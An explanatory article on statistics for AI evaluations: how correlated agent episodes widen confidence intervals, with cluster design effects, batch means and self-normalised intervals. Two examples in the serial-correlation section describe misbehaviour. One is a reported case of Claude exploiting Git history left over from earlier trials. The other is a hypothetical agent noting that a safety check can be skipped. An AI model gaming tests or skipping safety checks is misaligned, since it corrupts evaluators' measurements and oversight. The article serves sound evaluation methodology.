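# Confidence intervals for benchmark accuracy and safety rates when evaluation runs are correlated

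## What a benchmark interval measures, and how correlation widens it

An evaluation of an AI system usually produces a rate, such as the share of coding problems a model solves, or the share of runs in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) breaks a safety rule. A second evaluation of the same system would give a somewhat different rate by chance, and a confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for this variation. The usual formula for the interval assumes that the scored attempts are independent. In agent evaluations, attempts often share an environment, a source text, a running memory or a grader, and the formula then gives an interval that is too narrow, sometimes by a factor of three.

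Several statistical methods can account for correlation between attempts. Cluster methods require information about which attempts belong together. Batch means and self-normalised intervals, which come from computer simulation and time-series analysis, require the order in which the attempts ran. They work without an explicit model of the correlation, as long as it fades between attempts that are further apart in the run. How well any of these methods works on evaluation data depends on which rate the interval should contain and which attempts are correlated, and evaluation reports often state neither.

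### Trials, standard errors and coverage

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at a task. An agent's trial is also called an episode. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores each trial. All scores below are 0 or 1.

Suppose an agent violates a rule in 40 of 1,000 episodes, an observed rate of 4%. Another 1,000 episodes might give 3.5% or 4.6%. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the observed rate over hypothetical repeats of the whole evaluation. If the true rate is p, a single episode's score (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that, or 0.62 percentage points for p = 0.04 and n = 1,000.

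Averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve closely, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. So the textbook 95% interval, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for independent questions, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. This is the naive interval: the one that is right if the trials are independent. (Many published charts draw bars of one standard error instead. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value.)

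Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. This figure describes the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true rate or misses it. Checking coverage requires knowing the true rate and counting how often the intervals contain it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) does this for small benchmarks and finds that intervals based on the bell-curve approximation can have coverage well below 95%, even when the questions are independent.

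Correlation can make the naive interval even less reliable, including on larger samples. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. Qiu fixed the target in advance as the score over the whole pool of problems, then drew sets of 100 problems from the pool a thousand times. When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the naive interval contained the pool score in 99% of draws. (This exceeded 95% partly because sampling without replacement from a limited pool reduces variation in the score.) When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the interval contained the pool score in 51% of draws. The naive formula doesn't account for how many problems share a template, so the interval's width stayed between 13 and 14 percentage points while the actual standard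 deviation of the score rose from 2.65 to 9.24 points.

### The target decides which correlations count

Coverage refers to repeats, so it has no definite value until someone says what a repeat would redraw.

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of similar questions, so a repeat of the evaluation would use new ones. The interval is meant to contain the average score over that whole population. Alternatively, a repeat could keep the same questions and redraw only the model's answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy over the population "generalized accuracy" and accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy".

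The gap between them can be large. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Every rerun gives a score of exactly 50%, so the score has no sampling error as a measure of accuracy on this fixed benchmark. With 100 problems, the naive formula still gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. That standard error is correct for new problems from the same source, because a fresh set of 100 might contain 45 or 56 that the model can solve.

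Real data are close to this extreme. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem and prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Pooling a model's 495 runs as if they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems (the median ratio was 2.05) and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed 99 (1.96). With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

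Both errors have the same cause. Five runs on one problem share that problem's difficulty, which makes their scores correlated if the problem is a random draw, but if the problem is fixed, its difficulty is a constant and the runs are independent given that constant. More runs therefore keep narrowing the fixed-benchmark interval, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, but Zhou and colleagues estimate that even unlimited reruns would narrow the new-problems interval by only 14% for the median model.

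Some correlations still matter when the benchmark is fixed. If an overloaded server spoils a stretch of consecutive trials, a repeat of the evaluation would have its bad stretch somewhere else or not at all, so the failures add noise to the estimate of either target.

For safety rates, the population is usually the more interesting target, since hardly anyone cares about violations in 25 test environments for their own sake, but inferences about it are harder to justify. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems, so their sample is a census of one time window, and they describe the population reading as an idealisation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly gives the narrow reading of its intervals for MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, first, and says the wider one requires treating the items as representative of some population. An interval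 can account for random sampling, but not for someone picking environments because they were easy to build.

For a continuing deployment, the quantity to estimate is the long-run rate. If one agent works for one company for months with the same memory and files, this rate is the share of its episodes that would contain a violation if it went on indefinitely, and the data are a stretch of its history. Carry-over from one episode to the next matters most, because a stretch of 1,000 episodes might contain one long bad spell or none. Differences between this company and others are irrelevant. *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (Mizera, Pang and Yuan, 2015) estimates a similar long-run rate for models of gene networks, the probability of being in a certain set of states, from one simulated trajectory. It discards an initial "burn-in" period, when the starting point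 still affects the trajectory. A long-run rate exists only if the process settles down, which may never happen if the agent keeps learning or its developer keeps updating it.

### The variance of an average of correlated trials

Write σ² for the variance of one score, which is p(1 − p) for scores of 0 and 1. The variance of an average of n scores is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of different trials].

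The covariance of two scores is their correlation times σ². If the trials are independent, every covariance is zero and the variance of the mean is σ²/n. With 1,000 trials, the bracket contains 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances. If enough pairs share a correlation, the covariances can make up most of the total even when the correlation is too small to notice in any one pair.

Take clusters first. There are n trials in clusters of m each, trials in different clusters are independent, and two trials in the same cluster have correlation ICC, the intraclass correlation. Each trial has m − 1 partners, so there are n(m − 1) correlated ordered pairs, and the bracket becomes nσ² + n(m − 1) × ICC × σ². Dividing by n² gives

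variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the true variance divided by the variance under independence. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. The standard error and the width of the interval are both multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

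The ICC can also be read as the variance of the clusters' underlying rates divided by the total variance p(1 − p). It is 0 when all clusters have the same rate, and 1 when every cluster is all successes or all failures. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the ICC, with tasks as the clusters, to measure how reliable an agent evaluation is. A high value is desirable there because it means the agent behaves consistently on each task, but it makes the average less precise because a second attempt at a task mostly repeats the result of the first.

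Now let the 1,000 episodes with a 4% violation rate come from 25 environments with 40 episodes each, and let the ICC be 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8. The effective sample size is 1,000/8.8, or about 114 episodes, and the standard error is 1.84 percentage points instead of 0.62. The 95% interval widens from 2.8–5.2% to 0.4–7.6%. If the bell curve still holds, the naive interval has a coverage of about 49%. (With 25 clusters and a rare event the bell curve is itself doubtful, so even the wider interval is a first approximation.)

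With a mean violation rate of 4%, an ICC of 0.2 implies that the environments' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. This is only possible if most environments produce almost no violations and a few produce many. The measured rate therefore depends largely on how many of those few the evaluation happened to include.

Running more episodes in the same 25 environments would hardly help, because the effective sample size of a single cluster can never exceed 1/ICC. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes this limit for repeated ratings of one item by one model. On one benchmark, ten such ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With an ICC of 0.2, the limit is 5 effective trials per environment, or 125 in total, and 40 episodes per environment already yield 114. Spreading the same 1,000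 episodes over 100 environments would give 357 effective trials and a standard error of 1.04 points.

All of this assumes that the target is the rate across the population of environments. If the target is the rate in these 25 environments alone, only the within-environment variance, 0.8 × p(1 − p), contributes to the standard error, which falls to 0.55 points, slightly below the naive figure.

For trials in a running order, the natural assumption is that correlation depends on distance. Let r₁ be the correlation between neighbours, r₂ between trials two steps apart, and so on. There are n − k pairs at distance k, and each appears twice in the sum, so

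variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) rₖ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

*Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives this formula and its limit. If the correlations decay fast enough, the effect of the weights (1 − k/n) becomes negligible as n grows, and n times the variance approaches σ² × (1 + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + …). This limit is called the long-run variance. It is unknown, so methods for ordered data must either estimate it or cancel it.

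The simplest case with memory is a chain with two states, clean and violating, in which the next episode depends only on the current one. Let a be the probability that a violation follows a clean episode, and b the probability that a clean episode follows a violation. The long-run violation rate is a/(a + b), and the correlation between neighbours is r = 1 − a − b. Each further step multiplies the correlation by r again, so rₖ is r to the power k, the sum is a geometric series, and the factor in square brackets becomes

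1 + 2r/(1 − r) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

Mizera and colleagues write the same quantity in their sample-size formula as ab(2 − a − b)/(a + b)³, which equals p(1 − p)(1 + r)/(1 − r). At r = 0.6, the factor (1 + r)/(1 − r) is 4. If the violation rate is 4%, a violation then follows 1.6% of clean episodes and 61.6% of violating ones. A thousand such episodes estimate the rate only as precisely as 250 independent ones, and the standard error doubles to 1.24 percentage points. The factor is 1.5 at r = 0.2 and 19 at r = 0.9.

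A negative r would make the naive interval too wide. This could happen if a violation leaves a warning in the agent's memory that makes another violation less likely. For rare events in such a chain, the effect must be small, because r cannot fall below about −0.04 when the violation rate is 4%.

The correlation of 0.6 between neighbours widens the interval less here than the correlation of 0.2 within environments. The correlation between neighbours fades after a handful of episodes, while each episode has the full 0.2 correlation with all 39 others in its environment.

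### Clusters, carry-over and common shocks

The formulas correspond to different things that happen in agent evaluations, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Clusters arise when some episodes share something that others do not. For example, 40 episodes may take place in the same simulated company network, where the agent can reach the same carelessly stored password. If that password makes misuse more likely, many of the 40 will go wrong together, whatever order they ran in. Reading-comprehension questions about the same passage are also correlated, and Miller found that accounting for this made standard errors up to 3.05 times as large. The evaluator usually knows which items belong to which cluster and, with enough clusters, can estimate the uncertainty from the differences between cluster averages.

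Serial correlation arises when something persists from one episode to the next. An agent may write itself a note that a safety check is a nuisance and can be skipped, then act on that note until a later episode overwrites it, so violations occur in runs of consecutive episodes. Data left over from earlier trials can cause this even when nobody intended the agent to have a memory. Red Hat, a software company, reports that Anthropic caught Claude exploiting the Git history (the record of code changes) from previous trials, and advises that experiments should never share mutable state. An evaluator needs the order of the trials to measure serial correlation, and loses that order by shuffling the results before saving them.

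Clustering and serial correlation can occur together. If an agent keeps its memory within an environment and starts afresh in the next, its runs are serially correlated within each environment but not between environments. Treating each environment as a cluster accounts for both.

A common shock is a random influence that affects every trial at once. For example, if one grader prompt scores all 1,000 episodes, slightly stricter wording would raise the violation rate across all of them. The version of the agent software is another such influence when every run shares it. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing set-up moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks for coding agents, by 6 percentage points between the most and least generously resourced configurations. Running the benchmark on one configuration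 samples that influence only once.

The whole evaluation is then one cluster. If every pair of the n trials has correlation c, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)c], which approaches cσ² as n grows. At a 4% violation rate, c = 0.01 corresponds to a shared shift with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. This correlation caps the effective sample size at 100 and raises the standard error for 1,000 episodes to 2.05 points. Because the shift is the same for every trial, it does not affect the differences between them, and provably no method can recover its size from the scores alone.

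The shift is part of what the evaluation measures if the target is the violation rate as judged by this grader prompt on this software version, but it is noise if the target is the rate that any reasonable grader prompt would give. To detect that noise, the evaluator has to vary the prompt. Splitting the 1,000 episodes at random among ten independently written prompts turns one cluster of 1,000 into ten clusters of 100. If the prompt is the only source of the shift, the standard error falls from 2.05 to 0.87 points, and the evaluator can see the prompt's influence in the differences between the ten averages.

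## Theory of batch means: intervals from consecutive blocks

The method of batch means cuts an ordered run of trials into a few long blocks and treats each block's average as a single observation. A typical use in computer simulation is estimating the average wait in a queue, where each customer's delay carries over to the next. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Simulation Output* (Jeon, Chu and colleagues, 2023) traces the simulation literature back to a 1963 paper by Conway and mentions a 1946 precursor by Mahalanobis.

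The steps, for n trials and k blocks, are:

1. Keep the trials in running order and cut them into k consecutive blocks of m = n/k trials.
2. Average the scores within each block, which gives k block averages A₁, …, Aₖ.
3. Compute the overall average Ā and the standard deviation S of the block averages, where S² = Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)²/(k − 1).
4. Report Ā ± t(k − 1) × S/√k.

The multiplier t(k − 1) comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The heavier tails widen the interval to account for S being a rough estimate when there are few blocks. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 12.7 with two blocks and 2.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of blocks grows.

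Suppose 1,000 agent episodes contain 40 violations, and ten consecutive blocks of 100 contain 1, 0, 9, 7, 2, 3, 0, 11, 5 and 2 of them. The block rates have a standard deviation of 3.86 percentage points, so the estimated standard error is 3.86/√10, or 1.22 points. With the 95% t multiplier of 2.26 for nine degrees of freedom, the interval runs from 1.2% to 6.8%. Treating the episodes as independent would give 2.8% to 5.2%.

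Blocks help because the correlation between neighbouring blocks comes mainly from trials near their shared boundary, which are a small part of a long block. In the two-state chain with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring episodes, the averages of neighbouring blocks have a correlation of 0.11 if the blocks contain 10 episodes and 0.01 if they contain 100. The correlation inside blocks makes their averages differ more, and S includes all of this effect because it measures those differences.

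### Why the unknown variance cancels

The functional central limit theorem extends the ordinary central limit theorem from the average at the end of a run to the whole path of running sums. To construct this path, we subtract the true rate p from each of the n scores, add up the results one trial at a time, and divide each running sum by √n. We then rescale the horizontal axis so that the whole run has length 1, and write D(t) for the height of the path when a fraction t of the run is complete.

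According to the theorem, D(t) behaves more and more like τB(t) as n grows, where τ² is the long-run variance and B is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at zero. The changes in B over separate stretches of time are independent, and each is normal with a variance equal to the length of the stretch. A bad spell of five episodes takes up only half a percent of the time axis in a run of 1,000, so correlation between nearby trials affects the limit only through τ, which measures the size of the swings.

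Glynn and Iglehart (1990), in *Simulation Output Analysis Using Standardized Time Series*, showed that the batch-means interval is valid whenever this theorem holds. The argument has three steps.

First, a block average is a piece of the path. The scores in block i, minus p, add up to √n times the change in D over that block, and dividing by m = n/k gives

Aᵢ − p = (k/√n) × (change in D over block i).

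For large n, the change in D over an interval of length 1/k is close to τ times the change in B over the same interval. The block averages therefore behave like k independent normal observations with mean p and variance τ²/m.

Second, whether the interval contains p depends on the ratio of Ā − p to S/√k. The numerator equals D(1)/√n, so in the limit it is proportional to τ. The denominator is too, because doubling all the swings in the path doubles the differences between blocks. Both τ and the factors of √n therefore cancel. Computing the denominator doesn't require knowing p, because S depends only on the differences between each block's mean and the overall average.

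Third, the limit of the ratio has exactly a Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, for any fixed k of at least 2. The changes in Brownian motion over the k blocks are independent and normal, and the limit is their mean divided by its estimated standard error. The numerator depends on the endpoint B(1), which is independent of the "Brownian bridge" that determines the denominator (the path after subtracting the straight line from its start to its end).

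If the path converges, the ratio also converges by the continuous mapping theorem, which applies to any suitably continuous function of the path. The batch means ratio is only one such function. Glynn and Iglehart's proof works for any denominator that scales with the path and does not change when a straight line is added to the path, including the denominators in self-normalised intervals.

With k fixed, S² keeps fluctuating around the long-run variance however long the run becomes. The heavier tails of Student's t compensate for this, so the method is valid even without an accurate estimate of that variance.

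The theorem holds for four broad classes of process. An earlier report, *The Theory of Standardized Time Series* (Glynn and Iglehart, 1985), gives the conditions.

- Stationary φ-mixing processes, in which events far in the future are approximately independent of the past. ("Stationary" means that the probabilities don't depend on the position in the run.)
- Stationary strongly mixing sequences, which satisfy a weaker version of the same requirement. For scores of 0 and 1 the conditions on moments hold automatically, and it is enough for the measure of dependence to fall faster than 1/d, by some power, at distance d.
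- Stationary associated sequences, which have a form of positive dependence, if the covariances between trials have a finite sum.
- Regenerative processes, which return from time to time to a state from which they start afresh, if the stretches between returns aren't too variable. In the two-state chain every clean episode is such a state.

The long-run variance must also be positive in every class. An agent whose violation rate keeps drifting because it is still learning fits none of these classes. If a common shock shifts the rate, the theorem can hold only around the shifted rate, and the interval then estimates that rate.

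### What cancelling costs in width

Glynn and Iglehart proved that, in large samples, intervals that cancel τ have a larger expected half-width than intervals that use a consistent estimate of the long-run variance, meaning one that converges to the true value as the run grows. With a consistent estimate, the half-width of a 95% interval is 1.96 × τ/√n in the limit. Batch means can get arbitrarily close to this half-width on average, but only with more and more blocks.

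Reaching the minimum would require the denominator to equal a fixed multiple of τ. No continuous function of the path can do this, since two paths can be arbitrarily close together while one is much rougher than the other. The width of a cancelling interval therefore varies between evaluations by an amount proportional to 1/√n, the same rate at which the width itself shrinks. With the regenerative method, which estimates the variance from the stretches between fresh starts, this variation shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

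Glynn and Iglehart concluded that cancelling intervals are inferior in large samples, but left the comparison in small samples to future experiments. In their limit results, they treated a consistent estimate as if it had converged, and a good one is hard to get in practice. They also suspected that some processes satisfy the functional theorem even though the usual spectral estimates of the variance fail to converge. But the regenerative method works for some processes that don't satisfy the theorem, so neither approach covers strictly more cases.

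Later evidence suggests that the small-sample caveat was important. In one experiment, Alexopoulos and Seila (1996, *Implementing the Batch Means Method in Simulation Experiments*) simulated a queue of about 131,000 customers. With the number of blocks fixed at 16, the intervals had 94% coverage. A consistent method gave intervals that were 43% narrower but had 78% coverage.

### How many blocks

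Choosing the number of blocks, k, involves a trade-off. With too many blocks, each block is short, the averages of neighbouring blocks remain correlated, and the interval is too narrow. With too few, the t multiplier is large and the interval is wide and unstable.

Before 1982, researchers generally tried to use as many blocks as the data allowed. *Thirty Years of “Batch Size Effects”* (Nelson, 2011) describes a widely used rule by Fishman that starts with blocks of a single trial. It tests whether neighbouring block averages are correlated, doubles the block length if they are, and repeats until the test no longer detects correlation. If fewer than eight blocks are left, the rule reports failure. Block averages that pass the test may still be correlated, and a rule that stops at the first pass tends to choose blocks only just long enough for the test to miss the remaining correlation.

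Schmeiser (1982), in *Batch Size Effects in the Analysis of Simulation Output*, asked instead how much an evaluator loses by using fewer blocks than necessary. Suppose that up to some unknown number k*, the block averages are as good as independent and normal. Every k up to k* then gives correct coverage, and the only cost of a smaller k is a wider and more variable interval. That cost doesn't depend on the type of correlation or the length of the run, provided the unit of measurement is the true standard error of the average. These are some of the values that Nelson reproduces for a 95% interval:

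| Number of blocks k | Expected half-width (in true standard errors) | Standard deviation of the half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1 | 7.66 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 2.03 | 0.27 |
| 61 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| Limit | 1.96 | 0 |

Using more blocks narrows the interval, but most of the narrowing comes from the first ten. In the two-state example, where the true standard error for 1,000 episodes is 1.24 percentage points, two blocks would give an average half-width of 12.5 points, which is useless for a violation rate of 4%. Ten blocks give 2.7 points and thirty give 2.5. An unlimited number would give 2.4, only 11% less than ten blocks give.

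The variability of the width falls more slowly. At k = 10, the width's standard deviation is 24% of its mean, so two evaluations of the same agent could easily produce intervals of noticeably different widths. At k = 30, it is 13% of the mean. Schmeiser also looked at how often the interval contains values other than the true one, and Nelson reports that these results also support the conclusion that using more than about 30 blocks brings little benefit and some risk.

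The risk depends on how long the correlation lasts. For a run of 1,000 episodes from the two-state chain with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours, the batch-means estimate of the variance is on average 19% too low with 100 blocks, 6% with 30 and 2% with 10. If the correlation is 0.9, these shortfalls are 62%, 28% and 10%. For an evaluator who doesn't know which case applies, choosing 10 blocks over 30 increases the expected half-width by only 8%.

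Schmeiser's analysis applies only up to k* blocks. Some readers took it to mean that 30 blocks are always right, which Nelson calls a misinterpretation. In a short run k* may not exist, in which case even two blocks don't give a valid interval. Even when 30 blocks are valid, the interval may be too wide to be useful, and only a longer run can fix that.

In *Higher-Order Coverage Errors of Batching Methods via Edgeworth Expansions on t-Statistics*, He and Lam (2021) studied how quickly coverage approaches 95% when the number of blocks, k, stays fixed. For a symmetric interval, the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the block length. For a one-sided limit, such as an upper bound on a violation rate, it generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. In their experiments with the total amount of data fixed, the error tended to grow with the number of blocks, though not in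 every case.

For correlated data, He and Lam analysed only a modified method that discards some trials between blocks. Without this gap, the correlation between neighbouring blocks, which is of order 1/m, would affect the coverage error at the same order. Their theorems also require a smoothness condition that scores of 0 and 1 don't meet, because the number of violations in a block changes only in whole numbers. The rates are therefore only a guide for violation data, especially when a typical block contains only one or two violations.

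### Letting the number of blocks grow

If the number of blocks grows with the run, the batch-means estimate of the long-run variance can become consistent, and the interval's extra width disappears. Jeon and colleagues' consistency result requires the block length to grow without limit, but more slowly than the run. *Overlapping Batch Confidence Intervals on Statistical Functionals Constructed from Time Series* (2023) calls this the "small batch" regime, in contrast to the "large batch" regime, where each block stays a fixed share of the run.

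A common choice is the square-root rule, which uses about √n blocks of about √n trials. Justifying it requires a stronger assumption than the functional central limit theorem. Alexopoulos and Seila explain that a theorem by Damerdji justifies the rule if the gap between the unscaled running sum and a Brownian path grows more slowly than the fourth root of n. Strongly correlated processes can violate this condition. For 1,000 episodes, the rule gives about 32 blocks of about 32 episodes, so the variance estimate would be nearly 30% too low if neighbouring episodes had a correlation of 0.9.

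Fishman and Yarberry tried to combine the stability of fixed k with the shorter intervals of the square-root rule. Their ABATCH procedure periodically tests the block averages of a growing run for correlation. If the test detects any, ABATCH lengthens the blocks but keeps their number the same. Otherwise, it increases both the number and the length. A variant called LBATCH stops testing once the block averages pass, and follows the square-root rule from then on. ABATCH had clearly better coverage than LBATCH in Alexopoulos and Seila's queue experiments, which suggests that passing the test once is too little evidence to justify using the square-root rule for the rest of a run.

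### Overlapping blocks

Ordinary batch means depends on where the cuts happen to fall. If a bad spell of 20 episodes lies entirely within one block, it raises that block's average a good deal, but if a cut divides it, two blocks each get a smaller rise and S is smaller. Meketon and Schmeiser proposed in 1984 to use every possible block of length m: trials 1 to m, then 2 to m + 1, and so on to the end of the run. With Wᵢ as the average of the i-th such window, the estimate of the long-run variance is

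nm/[(n − m + 1)(n − m)] × Σ(Wᵢ − Ā)², with i running from 1 to n − m + 1.

Dividing this estimate by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so the usual formula for independent observations would be badly wrong, and the factor in front of the sum corrects for this. Alexopoulos, Goldsman and Wilson (2011) report in *Overlapping Batch Means* that the estimate has about the same bias as the separate-block version but only two-thirds of its variance in long runs. The computing time still grows only in proportion to n.

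The smaller variance has a modest effect on the interval. With overlapping windows, the limiting distribution isn't exactly Student's t, but a t distribution with degrees of freedom chosen to match the estimate's variance approximates it. For windows one-tenth as long as the run, Alexopoulos and colleagues' formulas give about 13 degrees of freedom instead of 9. This lowers the multiplier from 2.26 to 2.16 and makes the interval a few percent narrower without more data.

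Overlapping the windows does not reduce the bias that comes from making them too short. The length that minimises the mean squared error of the variance estimate (its squared bias plus its variance) grows with the cube root of n, and calculating it requires knowing the correlations. In the two-state chain with a correlation of 0.6, it is about 17 episodes for a run of 1,000. At that length the variance estimate is still about 11% too low on average, so the best length for estimating the variance is shorter than the best length for coverage. Schmeiser (2004), in *Simulation Output Analysis*, nevertheless came to recommend overlapping batches with lengths based on mean squared error. Longer windows are safer for an evaluator whose main worry is an interval that is too narrow.

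### One long run or many restarts

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 episodes could also start ten fresh agents and run each for 100 episodes. The interval formula is the same, with the agents' averages in place of the block averages, and Schmeiser's table applies equally. The agents' averages are independent. Alexopoulos and Goldsman (2003), in *To Batch or Not to Batch*, note that coverage is then exactly right if the averages are normal and each run starts in its settled state, whereas batch means leaves some correlation between blocks.

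A fresh agent usually doesn't start with its long-run behavior. With an empty memory, it may behave differently for its first few dozen episodes, and each restart repeats this phase. Suppose the violation rate is 2 percentage points below its long-run value for the first 50 episodes. This lowers the average by 0.1 points in one run of 1,000 episodes, but by a full point in ten runs of 100. All ten runs share this bias, so comparing their averages can't detect it.

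Longer runs don't always fix low coverage. Alexopoulos and Goldsman simulated a process with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps and added a start-up effect that faded as 1/√i, where i is the position in the run. With 20 restarts, the intervals contained the true mean about 51% of the time, whether each run had 500 steps or 2,500. With one run of the same total length, cut into 20 blocks, they contained it about 93% of the time.

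Longer runs did not help because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate. The start-up effect, 1/√i at step i, averages about 2/√m over m steps, and the standard error of an average over 20 runs of m steps is τ/√(20m). The bias is therefore 2√20/τ standard errors, whatever the value of m. For this process τ is about 4.4, so the bias is about two standard errors. In one long run the bias is 2/τ standard errors, which is less than half a standard error. When the start-up effect faded as 1/i, the coverage of both designs approached 95%.

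Deleting the beginning of each run reduces the bias, but ten restarts require ten deletions. Whitt (1991), in *The Efficiency of One Long Run Versus Independent Replications in Steady-State Simulation*, found that one long run is generally more efficient when the beginning of each run is deleted, and that its advantage increases with the amount deleted, though several runs are sometimes better. Glynn (1995), in *Some New Results on the Initial Transient Problem*, proved that a few long runs are better than many short ones in the limit if nothing is deleted. To judge how much to delete, Alexopoulos and Seila suggest plotting the block averages in order. If the first block's average differs noticeably from the others, the evaluator can drop that block and see how much the overall average changes.

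All of this assumes that the target is the long-run rate of one continuing deployment. If the target is instead the violation rate over the first 100 episodes of newly deployed agents, the start-up phase is part of what the evaluation should measure. Restarts are then the right design, because one long run contains only one start-up phase. If an agent starts afresh in each environment, cutting the run at each restart makes the blocks the same as the clusters.

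## Theory of self-normalised intervals

The width of a batch-means interval depends on the number of blocks, and the best number depends on how long the correlation lasts, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. A self-normalised interval uses no blocks. Its width depends on how the running average changes over the run, where the running average is the violation rate after one episode, after two, and so on to the last.

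### The interval and its multiplier

Write x̄ₖ for the average of the first k scores in running order, so that x̄ₙ is the overall average. The squared normaliser is

V² = (1/n²) × Σ k²(x̄ₖ − x̄ₙ)², with k running from 1 to n,

and the 95% interval is

x̄ₙ ± 6.74 × V/√n.

The quantity k(x̄ₖ − x̄ₙ) is how far the total after k episodes is ahead of or behind a steady pace. With 40 violations in 1,000 episodes, a steady pace would put 12 in the first 300, so a count of 10 at that point is 2 behind. V² is the average of the squares of these differences, divided by n.

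The ten blocks of 100 episodes in the batch-means example had 1, 0, 9, 7, 2, 3, 0, 11, 5 and 2 violations. The running count is 3 behind the steady pace of 4 per block after the first block, 7 behind after the second and 6 behind after the seventh. At the other block ends it is never more than 2 away. If each block's violations are evenly spaced, the average squared difference from the steady pace is about 8.7. V² is then 0.0087, V is 0.093, and the interval is 4% plus or minus 2.0 percentage points. Batch means gave plus or minus 2.8 points from the same counts. The self-normalised interval is narrower here because blocks with many violations happened to alternate with blocks with few, which kept the count close to the steady pace. The same blocks in another order would give a different V.

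The long-run variance τ² cancels as it does in batch means. Dividing k(x̄ₖ − x̄ₙ) by √n gives D(k/n) − (k/n)D(1), which by the functional central limit theorem behaves like τ times a Brownian bridge in a long run. V² averages the squares of these values, so it approaches τ² ∫₀¹ (B(t) − tB(1))² dt. The error of the overall average, √n(x̄ₙ − p), is D(1) and approaches τB(1). Both limits hold jointly, and dividing one by the other removes τ:

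√n(x̄ₙ − p)/V → B(1) / √[∫₀¹ (B(t) − tB(1))² dt].

The right-hand side is a standard normal variable divided by an independent random number that is sometimes close to zero, so its tails are much heavier than a normal distribution's. Its distribution doesn't depend on p, τ or anything else about the agent. *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series* (Shao, 2010) states the result for the square of this ratio and refers to a table of critical values in *Testing That a Dependent Process Is Uncorrelated* (Lobato, 2001). For a single rate, the squared ratio is below about 45 in 95% of cases, and the square root of that cutoff is the multiplier, 6.74.

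The multiplier is much larger than 1.96 because V is much smaller than τ. The squared height of a Brownian bridge at time t has mean t(1 − t), which averages 1/6 over the whole run, so V² averages τ²/6 in a long run.

### From Student's t to running estimates

Lavitas (2018), in *On some new advances in self-normalization approaches for inference on time series*, traces self-normalisation to William Gosset's 1908 paper on the t statistic, published under the name "Student". Gosset divided the error of an average by the standard deviation of the same observations, which cancels their unknown spread. This works only for independent observations, because the sample standard deviation leaves out the covariances between them.

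In *Simple Robust Testing of Regression Hypotheses*, Kiefer, Vogelsang and Bunzel (2000) avoided estimating the unknown variance separately in regression models with serially correlated errors. They transformed the estimated coefficients with a random matrix computed from the same data. Lobato then used a similar idea to test whether a series is uncorrelated when its terms may still depend on one another in other ways. Unlike earlier tests, Lobato's did not require the user to pick an arbitrary number, such as a cut-off distance for correlations.

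Shao built the normaliser from running estimates. In place of x̄ₖ, the formula for V² can use almost any statistic recomputed on the first k trials, as long as its error behaves like an average in large samples. The median and smooth functions of several averages both qualify. An evaluator could therefore put an interval around the number of violations per tool call, which is a ratio of two averages, without deriving a variance formula. Shao calls the choice of V "somewhat arbitrary", since other smooth functions of the path would also cancel τ.

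For quantities other than the average, Lavitas notes that the usual normaliser depends on the direction of time, because it always starts from the first trial, and proposes a time-symmetric version that performs better in finite samples. A plain violation rate doesn't have this problem, because reversing the run turns every lead into an equal lag and leaves V unchanged.

### A variance estimate that never settles

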